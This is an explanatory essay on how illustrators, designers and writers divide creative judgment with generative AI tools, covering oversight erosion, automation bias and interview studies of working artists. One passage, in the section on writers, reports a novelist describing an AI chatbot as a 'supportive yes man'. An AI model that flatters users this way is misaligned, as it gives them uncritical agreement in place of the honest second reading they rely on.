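# How creative professionals divide judgment with generative tools

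## Creative decisions and how their review can weaken

A generative tool is software that produces text, images, sound or code from a prompt or an example. A painter may use one to make forty rough compositions in a morning, a novelist to list period surnames, and a game studio to write several hundred lines for shopkeepers whom the player meets once. In every case, somebody has to settle what the tool may decide and what a person decides. Creative judgment means a person's decision about what a work should be, which options to consider, which to keep, or whether the work is finished.

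Many professionals want to use the tool for production but make the creative judgments themselves. One designer surveyed in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) asked that AI "help me do more, not take the wheel entirely." This depends on how well the person reviews the tool's output, and review can weaken even when everyone involved keeps doing it.

### One book cover, from brief to credit

In an invented example, a publisher needs a cover for a novel about a woman who lost a finger as a child and rakes salt on the Adriatic coast in 1911. The art director hires a freelance illustrator who works partly with an image generator.

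The first decision, made in the **brief**, is what the cover has to do. The Australian Society of Authors describes a discussion in which marketing, sales, publicity, editorial and design staff "position" the book by deciding on its readers, genre and place in the market. An in-house designer then reads the book and makes notes on tone and imagery. Suppose the brief for the salt novel calls for a serious historical look and requires that the woman's hand be visible.

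At the **concept** stage the illustrator decides which idea should carry the brief, such as the hand on the rake or the white pans from above. A tool can also propose ideas, and its proposals affect which ideas anyone considers. The decisions at the **variants** stage are how many versions to make and how they should differ. C&T Publishing's *Front Cover Design* mentions three to six options, which go to the chief executive, the publisher and the creative director. An image generator can produce hundreds in an afternoon, so the illustrator now also chooses, usually without a record, which half-dozen the art director will see.

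**Selection** means choosing among options that someone or something else has produced. In Penguin's *How do you design a book cover?* a designer describes presenting several visuals to the editorial team, the heads of departments and the managing director. Comments in such meetings can be specific, and on its news pages for authors Penguin Random House gives the example of someone who loves the art but prefers the type in the third "comp", or mock-up. Sometimes none of the approaches suits the book and the team starts again.

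**Correction** means deciding what is wrong with the chosen version and how much of it to redo. For the salt novel, someone has to check that the image shows the right number of fingers. **Sign-off** is the final decision that a piece can be delivered or published, and whoever makes it takes responsibility for the piece. It can take more than one round. After the author and agent approve a cover, Penguin Random House shows it to a much larger sales group "with fresh eyes", and sometimes the designers have to start again. **Credit** comes last, when the publisher decides whom to name and what to tell readers about the tool. Legal tests of human authorship also affect this decision.

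A generative tool can enter at nearly any of these points. The AI users in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* tended to describe exploring ideas first, then making prototypes, then refining work for the client.

### Delegation and erosion

Delegation means knowingly handing a task or decision to the tool. An illustrator who tells the generator to fill in the distant salt pans has delegated them, and could identify that part if the art director asked. The same illustrator may paint the hand without any software. The hand is then a reserved zone, a part of the work that the professional does not let the tool work on.

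Oversight is review by a person who has their own standard, enough time, and the power to reject or change the output. Oversight erosion is the gradual loss of one or more of these conditions, without anyone choosing it, while the review step formally remains. Suppose the salt novel becomes a series. By the fourth book, the calendar still has an entry for "cover review", but the art director looks at the variants for a minute between two meetings and approves one.

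Creative professionals can hand over production without losing their judgment. Most people in a cover meeting did not make the options they judge, editors judge chapters that other people wrote, and film directors reject takes that an actor performed and a cinematographer lit. *The generative paradox* (2026) separates making from control: a person can keep their capability while AI does the execution, and can remain the author while AI controls the framing and strategy. An illustrator who paints every stroke of a composition that the tool proposed and nobody questioned may have given up more judgment than one who decides the composition and lets the tool render it.

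A serious objection to the comparison with art directors is that many of them learned to judge covers by making covers. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026), written from a practitioner's perspective, argues that judgment forms slowly through the "friction of making". If a tool removes that friction too early, open-ended authoring may turn into arranging and refining outputs that already embody a visual logic. The argument rests on practice and theory rather than measurements, and it applies most to beginners, because the worry is about tools that arrive "before judgment has formed". A small result described in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points the same way. Students rated design proposals from the language model GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Expertise and baseline creative ability predicted how good the revisions were, but accuracy in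 judging the model's ideas did not. The study measured revision, so it doesn't show who selects well, but it suggests that people who judge a tool's output well won't necessarily be good at improving the work.

### When selection is real judgment

Four conditions separate selection that exercises judgment from selection that merely completes a step.

| Condition | On the salt novel's cover | Sign that it has lapsed |
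|---|---|---|
| An independent standard | The art director can say, before seeing any option, what the cover must do | All the reasons for approval come from the image itself, and nobody can name what would have failed |
| Sight of alternatives | The options differ in idea, and the art director can ask what the illustrator discarded | The options are near copies of one picture, or a single option arrives ready for a yes |
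| Time | The reviewer can compare the image with the brief and the relevant chapters | Minutes per piece fall as the number of pieces rises, and comments shrink to "fine" |
| Power to reject | A refusal leads to new work, with room for it in the schedule and budget | Refusals stop, or the piece goes out regardless |

The missing finger shows why the standard has to be independent of the picture. A reviewer who knows image generators' reputation for botching hands, but who has not read the novel, will see four fingers and order a fifth. The review then puts a mistake into a correct picture, even though the reviewer is attentive and has time and authority.

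These conditions resemble those that scholars of AI oversight have set out for other fields. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) require four things of an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two concern the person more than the procedure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects fitting intentions to the design of the job, because an overseer has to stay willing, as well as able, to do the work diligently.

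A freelance illustrator working alone with a generative tool has a further difficulty, because the person who wants the picture finished by five o'clock is also its first reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a task loop inside an oversight loop. The overseer monitors the output, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and one person can have a role in both loops, as the illustrator does. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), commercial chat providers disclose that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check the responses, which leaves much of the oversight to the user.

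The four conditions did not always hold before generative tools arrived. A cover designer in Van Schneider's *behind the scenes of book cover design* admits that deadlines and an abundance of projects sometimes make it impossible to read the manuscript. A designer who hasn't read it starts with a weaker standard, even when no AI is involved. Any claim that a tool has weakened review should use this ordinary, imperfect practice as its baseline.

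### What research on automation predicts

Psychologists began studying people who supervise machines long before machines could generate images. The classic paper is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short work mainly about operators in process industries such as chemical plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes the operator less able to do either.

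Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays when unused. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one, and will need the skill when something unusual has happened. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first generation of monitors, all former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The worry about young illustrators, four decades later, is similar.

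Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Industrial plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could likewise fill in an approval form for covers without noticing what is on them.

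*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two effects that researchers had mostly studied separately. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually performed well, and it appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence or judgment. It leads people to miss what the machine fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instruction alone does not remove them. Complacency could lead an art director with nine other covers due that week to check a usually reliable tool's images less carefully. An art director who dislikes an image but approves it because the tool ranked it first is showing automation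 bias.

Later evidence supports the general picture, with large variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer. The effort finding applies easily to an image that takes one click to approve and an hour to repaint. Skills may also decline. *Erosion of professional skills caused by artificial intelligence?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises a 2025 study of endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After three months of intermittent work with AI, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes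 in the clinics, and spotting a polyp is a narrower skill than judging a cover.

Some evidence suggests that professionals may be less prone to automation bias when the task fits their expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had domain experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, and three others that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker effects. The sample is small, and the older aviation research found bias even in pilots, who had a stake in the outcome. Still, an illustrator whose name goes on a book jacket has reasons to look closely that a crowd worker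 lacks, and many such professionals probably check well.

### Oversight on paper

Recent writing on AI governance describes how review can continue as a procedure after the conditions for independent judgment are gone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review. It reports a repeated warning in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is sufficiently fluent. Generative tools can overload reviewers and produce fluent output at the same time. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*,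 add that organisations have a motive to leave the human's role vague, since the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe whatever the human does.

Some of these papers treat the decline as inherent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a cycle in which reviewing needs expertise and expertise needs practice, but the system has taken over the practice, until oversight "becomes a signature". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, goes further and calls the usual promise incoherent, because real oversight demands the same time and attention that adoption was supposed to free.

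That second argument is too strong for creative work. A detective who reviews an AI summary of a case file may have to reread the file to know what the summary left out, but an art director can see in two seconds that a cover is muddy or that the title disappears into the sky, which is far less time than the image took to paint. The argument does hold for checking the cover against the manuscript, where the finger is mentioned. That check is slow, and a hurried reviewer can skip it without the meeting looking any different.

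Telling the two kinds of review apart requires measurement. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override the system. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. They also warn against relying on the approval rate alone, because reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged either when the model is very good or when the review is ceremonial. Similarly, if an art director has not refused a cover in a year, the review may have become ceremonial, or the illustrator may have learned what the art director likes.

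### Why creative work gives fewer warnings

Most automation research studies tasks with a right answer that somebody eventually learns. For example, a tank overflows, or a missed polyp turns up at the next examination. These failures do harm, but the reviewer learns from them that the checking has slipped.

Readers will write in about some defects in a cover, such as a missing letter in the author's name or an extra finger on a hand. Other poor choices may never produce an error signal. Suppose the art director approves a competent but slightly generic picture of a woman at sunset, when one of the discarded options would have suited the book far better. The book sells 6,000 copies. Nobody can know how many it would have sold with the other cover, and the author, who never saw that cover, is content. By Bainbridge's account, this kind of judgment develops through use and feedback. Here the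 feedback is missing, so the art director may reasonably conclude that one minute of review was enough.

Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but failures in generated work are often hard to notice. A weak generated image has finished lighting and texture, so it doesn't invite comment the way a weak, unfinished-looking pencil rough does. Where no correct answer exists, reviewers can judge the image only by their own standard, which can shift toward whatever the tool has been showing them, an effect researchers call fixation.

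The lack of a correct answer also has an advantage for the professional, who can reject the tool's suggestion without proving it wrong. An art director, unlike a radiologist looking at a scan, can refuse a picture because it is dull.

### The arithmetic of missed pieces

Volume makes all of this worse, and simple multiplication shows by how much. Let a piece be unfit if a careful reviewer with the brief and enough time would reject it. Then

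unfit pieces that pass = pieces × share unfit × share missed

where the last term is the fraction of unfit pieces that the reviewer fails to catch. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the salt novel needs promotional pictures. In the first year an illustrator makes 20, of which 10% are unfit, and the art director misses 5% of those: 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1, or one bad picture in every ten such campaigns. A year later the marketing department generates 400 versions for different shops and social media sites. The unfit share is still 10%, but the art director now misses 20%: 400 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 8.

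The total is eighty times larger. If the art director had checked as well as before, 2 unfit pieces would have got through at the new volume. Weaker checking accounts for the other 6. To get back to 0.1 at the new volume, the art director would have to miss only one unfit piece in 400, far fewer than originally. Four hours of review allows 12 minutes for each of 20 pictures, but only 36 seconds for each of 400. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 400 would take 80 hours.

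The volume term is the realistic part of the example. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) relays the argument that generative AI makes plausible work abundant, while organisations still evaluate it with habits formed when there was less of it, such as occasional review and reliance on a few expert gatekeepers. Tool research has also paid less attention to evaluation than to generation. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* cites a survey of publications on creativity-support tools in which 45% dealt with generation and 18% with evaluation.

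The rise in the missed share from 5% to 20% is a contestable assumption. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that some experiments found more reliance on the machine under time limits and others found less. A publisher could estimate its own figure by planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci suggest. If the art director catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the missed share is about 20%.

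A better tool would lower the share of unfit pictures, but this may help less than one would expect. If 2% of 400 pictures were unfit and the reviewer still missed a fifth of those, an average of 1.6 unfit pictures would pass. But a reviewer who encounters a fault only once in fifty pictures is working with the kind of reliable system that makes people complacent. If the reviewer then missed half of the unfit pictures, 4 would pass.

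The formula also treats faults as independent, but one careless prompt can give the heroine five fingers in all 400 pictures, and the reviewer will then catch either all of these errors or none. It counts only bad work that someone accepted, not good work that the reviewer rejected or that nobody thought to make. Those losses may be larger on a single cover, where one image is chosen from hundreds.

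### What different kinds of evidence can show

Each way of studying how often professionals keep the four conditions gives only part of the answer. Interviews show what people intend to delegate, what they intend to reserve for themselves, and why, but people can hardly report lapses they did not notice. Surveys show how common a stated practice is among those who answered, and they also rely on self-report. Researchers who observe the work can notice a one-minute review that an interview would miss, but few can sit in a studio for long, and people may check more carefully when watched. Transcripts of sessions with a tool record what the person asked for, accepted and changed. They omit whatever happened on paper or in the person's head, so a suggestion accepted at once may have met a standard the person formed over twenty years.

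Experiments can show that a tool's suggestion changed someone's decision, because the researcher controls who sees the suggestion, but they usually involve short tasks and participants with little at stake. Published failures, such as a printed book with a chatbot's reply left in the text, prove that a particular review failed. They can't be used to calculate how often reviews fail, because the faults that reviewers caught never reached the public.

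## What illustrators and digital painters hand over

Few researchers have followed the same artists long enough to see a division of labour with a generative tool form and then change. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 Chinese digital painters through social media, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, and held interviews once a year from 2021 to 2025. Digital painters make two-dimensional pictures in software such as Photoshop or Procreate, for illustration, games, animation or concept design (the early pictures that settle how a character or place will look). Fourteen of the painters gave interviews in 2025, and 13 took part every year.

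*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described these painters. Both papers list 17 people with identical ages, education and years of drawing, so they amount to one study. The earlier paper adds yearly ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, the interview questions, and each painter's field and type of client by year. Several quotations differ between the papers by more than a new translation would explain, perhaps because they come from different passages of the same interview. The quotations are therefore better evidence of what a painter meant than of the exact words.

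### From refusal to delegation

In 2021 only one of the 17 painters reported using generative AI in creative work. The term then covered style filters, avatar makers and crude early image generators, and P3 (the researchers identify painters by number) treated them as toys. A year later AI pictures filled the art forums and many of the painters were angry. P5, who worked in animation, said she draws a forest from a particular place she has been, while the software works out what a forest "statistically looks like". Dismissive words such as "ugly" and "trash" appear 155 times in the 2022 transcripts and 34 times in the 2023 transcripts. The painters' average rating of AI in creative work fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024.

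By then many of them were handing over parts of the job. P6 kept AI-generated comic characters on her phone and borrowed their colour schemes. P2 generated backgrounds. P15, a graphic designer who worked for publishers, gave the tool a general idea and showed the client the rough sketch it produced. According to Meng and colleagues, the painters kept the final selection, the corrections, their signature style and responsibility for delivery.

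The researchers describe all of these as bounded tasks, but some involve far more creative judgment than others. Adding a background behind a finished figure settles little about the picture, whereas a rough sketch can settle the pose, the viewpoint and the idea itself. The painter has less room to change them once a client has approved the sketch. It isn't clear from the published interviews whether P15 looked at thirty sketches and rejected all but one, or showed the client the first one.

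Better software could explain much of the change in attitude. A painter whose standards stayed the same from 2022 to 2024 might have rejected the early pictures and accepted the later ones, and the researchers did not try to separate the effect of improved tools from that of changing habits and norms. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the interviews. Worry that AI makes artworks alike fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024 and stayed roughly level in 2025, yet six of the 14 painters interviewed that year complained that AI pictures had become monotonous. A painter can tire of AI pictures in general and still believe that their own use of the tool does no harm.

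### The face, the sketch and the painter with nothing left to reserve

P6 works in game art for a large company. By 2025 she used AI for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes a rough layout, but refused to use it for characters' faces, where she sees their expression and personality. If the tool designed the face, she said, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". The face is a reserved zone with a clear boundary on the canvas. But reserving it protects less than it seems to, because when the tool supplies the layout, it helps determine how large the face is, where it sits and what the viewer notices before it.

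P14, who paints as a hobby, divides her work by stage. She always draws the sketch first, by hand, so the tool has to work within her composition. The tool lays in the base colours, then she fixes whatever looks wrong and does the final pass and the details herself. She handed over colouring because that was where she always got stuck. The choice is sensible, but she now has to correct the part she finds hardest, with less practice at doing it. Still, she says there is always something to fix, which suggests that she checks the tool's work closely.

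Two other painters said they would confine AI to early ideation so that their work would not become "AI-ized". P14's arrangement is nearly the reverse, since she keeps AI out of that stage. Both approaches can feel like protecting one's authorship. Which one protects more judgment depends on how strongly an early suggestion influences the later work, which experiments on fixation could test.

P4, a design student who painted as a hobby, found no such arrangement. In 2022 he had called AI images "visual gibberish." By 2025 he was going through his skills one at a time. He thought AI could do composition and colour and that its line quality was almost there, and he was no longer sure about character design or visual storytelling. "I just don't know where I fit," he said. His list covers what a painter can do but leaves out deciding what a picture is for or which of twenty versions is any good,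 where a working art director would probably have started. But P4 had spent years acquiring the skills on the list, and it isn't much comfort that the remaining job is one he never trained for.

The interviews are good evidence that these boundaries matter to the people who set them, but weaker evidence that they keep to them. The interview guide includes questions about the stages at which the painter used AI and how its output entered the work, but none of its listed questions covers how long the painter examined an output or how often they rejected one. The reserved zones in this study are therefore self-reported, and nobody compared P6's layered files with her account. Two of the four cases above also concern people without clients, and P14 has time for a careful final pass partly because no one is waiting for the picture.

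### Pressure from peers, clients and pay

P10 went from painting as a hobby to making game art at a large company during the study. In 2022 he didn't want to use AI, but colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat and he felt "out of touch" when he ignored them. By 2024 he still believed his own work looked better, "but that doesn't matter". He said he had no choice, because the tool could finish in a minute what took him ten days.

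That last remark describes a failure that training P10 to look more carefully would not fix. He can tell that the output falls short of his own standard, but he lacks the power to act on that because everyone around him has accepted the faster picture.

Clients also pushed teams toward AI. P6 recalled one who asked almost casually in 2024 whether her team used AI for concept sketches, while the team was still debating it. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. P8, who did game art at a large company, thought in 2022 that AI could not handle what his studio relied on, such as composition and mood. By 2025 he had left. He had earned around 7,000 RMB, and he knew of others in the industry being offered half that, on the understanding that AI would make up the difference.

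In 2025, professionals rated their worry about falling demand at only about 2.5 out of 10 on average. But that average covers five painters the researchers picked for complete records and stable professional status, so it leaves out P8 and anyone else the market had already pushed out.

Accounts from elsewhere describe similar bargaining, though they don't establish how common the pressure is. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, Israt Jahan, who does social media marketing, says clients offer less for a design because "I can do this with AI, too." Another freelancer saw the informal minimum for a logo fall from five dollars to between one and three, though he first blamed inexperienced underbidders, and also blamed template sites and AI. Only three participants in the study described price pressure directly. The Association of Illustrators'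 *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a call for evidence from British illustrators, lists lower fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in the commissioning process as effects that some already see. Adobe, which sells generative tools, reports in *The Future of Creative Work* that pitch deadlines have shrunk from weeks to days.

Many illustrators resist using generative tools. Most of the 378 visual artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) never use image generators. The type of work may matter a good deal. *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026), a study of a tool for exploring art styles, lists 11 illustrators and five concept artists among its participants. Seven of the illustrators made roughly no AI-assisted pictures in a week, while every concept artist made at least some. A tool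 study with 16 such participants can't settle whether the type of work matters, but the difference is plausible. A client may accept a rough concept drawing because it is a step towards a game or a film, whereas an illustration is usually what the client is buying.

### From one drawing a week to three or four a day

P2 said that one concept drawing a week used to count as fast at her company. With AI she can produce three or four a day for about the same money. Because she delivers faster, clients ask for more options and more rounds of revision. The economist Makridis, in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, also sees signs that creative work is becoming more iterative and "output dense", possibly before pay adjusts.

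Assuming a week of five eight-hour days, a drawing used to take about 40 hours. At three drawings a day, each takes about 2.7 hours, and at four a day, each takes 2. That time has to cover prompting, waiting, correcting and talking to the client as well as judging the picture.

The new figure limits how much time P2 can spend on judgment per drawing, which includes comparing options, checking the drawing and deciding what to change. If this used to take a tenth of her time, or four hours, it no longer fits, even if the tool does all of the painting. If it took a twentieth, or two hours, she could in principle still do all of it. So she must now spend less time on judgment per drawing if it once took more than about 5% to 7% of her working time.

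Nobody measured that percentage, and a painter's hours don't divide so neatly. Someone who spends an afternoon on a sleeve may notice that the arm is wrong, or that the figure should face the other way. Handing over the sleeve removes that chance, which would make the loss larger than the calculation suggests. But three drawings in a day may be three options for one character, so that one decision about the character covers all three.

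The example cannot prove that P2's work got worse, or even that she now judges it carelessly. It rests on one person's recollection, with no log of hours, and on how much she *can* produce, which may be more than she usually does. She also changed jobs. The earlier paper lists her as an illustrator for small companies until 2024 and as a concept designer for private clients in 2025, so her old and new drawings may differ in size, finish and purpose.

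One illustrator who did keep a log reports using the saved time very differently. In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) recorded the hours he spent on two of his own picture books of 15 illustrations each, one painted by hand and one made with the image generator Midjourney. The total fell from 2,162.8 hours for the painted book to 320.4 for the Midjourney book, and the main rendering stage fell from 1,203.6 hours to 1.2. But Kawa then spent 235 hours finishing the generated pictures by hand, including 72 on making the style consistent across pages and 44 on faces and expressions. The work on faces and expressions took nearly three hours per illustration, which is more than P2 has for a whole drawing.

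Kawa presents this as time reinvested in judgment and finishing. Finishing did rise from 28% of the hours to 73%, but it fell from 603 hours to 235, so the second book got less than half as much hand-finishing as the first. Whether it needed as much is a matter of taste, and the study's only judge is Kawa, who made both books. He also used some 200 of his earlier pictures as style references and didn't count the time he spent building his software. His case still differs from P2's. Both used AI to cut the hours per picture drastically, but Kawa spent about 16 hours finishing each one, while in P2's account much of the gain went to clients who wanted more.

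### Learning the tool by trial and error

Painters who keep the sketch or the face for themselves still have to judge what the tool did with everything else, which is harder without a good understanding of how it works. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied how artists and hobbyists develop that understanding. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 159, and then watched 17 do image tasks both with and without a plain-language tutorial.

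Nearly all of the 17 said the tutorial helped them understand how the software reads a prompt, but four resisted using it fully because they feared it would limit their creative instincts. One said she goes by intuition and doesn't like guidance in creative work. This is a minority view even within the study. In the survey, 53% preferred tutorials by third parties such as YouTubers, and 30% preferred to experiment alone. People who avoided tutorials complained about jargon more often than about lost freedom.

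It is somewhat inconsistent to protect one's instincts from a tutorial but not from the image generator, since the first picture it produces is guidance too. The participants also understood the software less well than they thought. Ten of the 17 had agreed beforehand that they understood how it worked, but ten, not necessarily the same ones, believed that it searches the web for pictures and combines them, or fetches them from a stored collection. When results disappointed them, several blamed their own prompts. "I don't think it's AI's problem," said one. People who reason like this will probably keep rewording the prompt when it would be better to reject the attempt and draw the image themselves.

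The sessions also show why self-reports need to be treated with caution. One participant rated himself "not confused" after a task in which his first few images lacked the cat the task was about. The researchers knew this because they were in the session, a check that Meng and colleagues did not have on their painters. But the tasks in these sessions lasted seven minutes at most, six of the 17 participants were enthusiasts rather than visual artists, and three had never used an image generator. Professionals who have used a generator daily for a year may well have a better understanding of how the tool behaves, even if their theory of how it works is wrong.

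### Designers who recorded their own decisions

Five design academics in New Zealand, all with industry experience, documented their process in more detail. They worked through two invented advertising briefs while thinking aloud, recording their screens and keeping their prompts. They had to try AI first for each part of the job and note each time they gave up on it.

*Expert Eyes, Machine Hands* covers the first brief, a campaign for an energy drink with ingredients from the Amazon, made with OpenAI's tools. The designers often kept control deliberately. One wanted thin, minimal lettering, got "fat logos", and drew the typography himself. Another merged two generated logos into one she liked, and noticed that a third looked too much like Nike's. A third designer sometimes withheld the full brief, because the tool "jumps the gun" once it has the context. The designers also noticed that the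 tool narrowed its answers without being asked. Two of them mostly used ChatGPT for programming or data work, and its memory of those chats pulled its answers towards analysis, with one receiving Python code while designing a drink.

For the second brief in *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice*, Matthews, Nairn and colleagues (2026) allowed ten days and any generative tools. The product was a breakfast cereal made from a fictional grain called Nord Grain Zero. One system generated packaging copy that treated "Zero" as zero calories, which would have breached New Zealand's health regulations, but the designer caught it. Other designers caught a misspelt "Scandinavian" and a Norse goddess in Greek style. When one tool unexpectedly used small zeros as a decorative motif, the designer saw at once that this suited the name and kept it.

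All five nevertheless said that they became complacent and settled for work that was "passable" or "adequate". The recordings and the group discussion show how this happened. Correcting one element often disturbed another, so a designer would fix the text and lose the layout. One spent more than fifteen minutes prompting for a simple halo around a logo, then gave up and accepted a worse result. Many accepted outputs they thought would fail a normal internal review, because the last ten percent took too much time and effort.

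This resembles the annotation experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. It is not automation complacency in the usual sense, because the tools were unreliable and the designers saw the faults they let through. They kept their standard, as P10 did, but applying it had become too much work.

The rules of the exercise caused some of that extra effort. The designers had to try AI first, so they could not decide at the start to make the logo themselves, and because the cereal was invented, there was no client to reject a bad box. The five were also studying themselves, which may have made them unusually alert to their own lapses or unusually willing to admit them. Several broke the rule and went back to their traditional software, sometimes just to flip a poster. In ordinary work they could have done so immediately, if the deadline allowed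 it.

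## What writers hand over

Unlike the New Zealand designers, who studied themselves, Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) studied other people for *From Pen to Prompt*. They interviewed 18 creative writers who already used generative tools regularly, and watched each of them write for about half an hour, in one case on a recording. The writers shared their screens and worked on their own novels, poems, essays and songs. The fieldwork ran from November 2023 to July 2024. Nearly all the writers had used ChatGPT, and some had moved on to programs such as NovelAI and Novelcrafter, which generate prose inside the manuscript.

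Guo and colleagues explain the writers' choices by their values, their relationship with the tool and their strategies, which all affect one another. The values are authenticity (the text sounds like its author), ownership (the author controls it and feels it is theirs), creativity and craftsmanship. The relationship is the role a writer gives the tool, such as assistant, junior co-writer, ghostwriter, editor or muse. One romance novelist named three roles in a single session. Strategies are practical choices about which program to open, what to ask it for and what to do with the answer.

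Writers who share a value can adopt opposite strategies. An essayist and a fanfiction writer both cared about ownership, but the essayist refused to use any line from ChatGPT because there was no proper way to credit it. The fanfiction writer kept generated text and felt like a film director whose actor had done a good take.

### Three writing sessions

Writers turned to the tool when they didn't know what they wanted to say or how to say it. Otherwise, they usually wrote without it.

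A songwriter began with a general topic and asked ChatGPT for themes, characters and settings. One phrase that stood out in the replies became the song's title. The songwriter also used the tool to restructure verses, but became uncomfortable once it had generated more than a few lines, and wondered "how much am I losing myself". Many writers guard the premise, but this songwriter let the tool contribute to it and instead limited how much text it wrote.

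A poet asked ChatGPT for material on a theme, picked out phrases, collected them by colour in a separate document and arranged them into a poem. The tool supplied much of the wording, and the poet decided what to keep and how to order it. Poets have long made poems from found text this way.

In the third case, a novelist working on a romance series handed over more. The novelist used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to bring chapter prose generated by Novelcrafter closer to the intended scene, moving back and forth between the two programs and keeping track of ideas in a separate notebook. The novelist still decided what the scene should be, but described the AI as a "supportive yes man", which would make it a poor second reader.

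Another romance novelist, working in an unfamiliar genre, let the tool create the main plot to write the book faster. The book felt less and less like the novelist's own, so they gave the tool less to do in the next one. The novelist told the researchers this from memory, but the account describes someone noticing a loss of control and reversing it.

The study is strong evidence that these writers set limits on purpose. They could explain their choices while a researcher watched them work, and some had revised their limits with experience. The study is weaker evidence of how well they reviewed the suggestions they accepted, since Guo and colleagues do not count how many each writer rejected. The researchers also recruited partly from AI forums and left out writers who refuse to use AI. At least one participant worked faster than usual because someone was watching.

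Income may matter as much as values. Guo and colleagues name four writers who depend on writing for a living, and all four were among the five who let the tool generate whole scenes or chapters. One of them said, "The more books I put out, the more money I make." But all four were also working on romance novels, a genre in which readers expect new books quickly, so the study cannot separate the effect of money from that of genre.

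*From Pen to Prompt* opens with the writer Ted Chiang's argument that art results from many choices. By his estimate, a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, and a 100-word prompt only about 100. In the sessions, writers also made many choices after the prompt, when they retried, cut and rewrote. But if a novelist turns a 100-word outline into a 1,000-word scene and rewrites 200 words of it, that makes about 300 choices by Chiang's count, plus the decision to keep the other 800 words. Whether that decision counts as one choice or hundreds depends on how closely the novelist reads those words. One of the four novelists said of finished work, "I have read every single word," but nobody observed that reading.

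### Why voice is not a mechanical task

Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, asked 20 current or former freelance science journalists about hypothetical tools for writing pitches, the short proposals freelancers use to try to sell stories to editors. The journalists clicked through mock-ups of an open chat, a form with separate steps and settings, a critic that flagged problems of accuracy, clarity and bias, and a program that drafted the whole pitch from the journalist's past work.

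Half of the writers ranked the critic first. Five preferred the drafting program, but they valued it for finding suitable outlets and calls for pitches. The writers were generally willing to let a tool find studies, datasets and possible interviewees, provided they chose which to use. Most wanted the central idea to be their own, and nearly all rejected generated text for the important parts of a pitch. One described fixation, saying that once a machine has proposed an angle, "you don't see it in any other way".

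They also resisted a slider that would change the tone of a draft, though this seems a smaller intervention than pointing out a factual error, since it leaves the facts and the argument unchanged. One journalist noticed the inconsistency, saying that the critic's corrections for clarity and accuracy were also suggested words, "but this feels different".

There are good reasons for the difference. A journalist can check a correction for accuracy against the scientific paper, but can judge a change of tone only by their own sense of how they write, which they develop by writing. Several journalists also said they work out what a story is about while drafting, so choosing the words is part of the thinking. Editors also use the pitch to judge whether an unfamiliar freelancer can write the article. A voice that comes from the tool misleads the editor, and if the pitch succeeds, the journalist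 may need the tool again to make the article match.

The journalists were predicting their own behaviour, and they named exceptions. Some said they would accept a generated first draft when they were exhausted, when they expected a rejection anyway, or when the story was routine and based on a press release. Early-career freelancers, whose voices have had the least time to form, found the faster options especially attractive.

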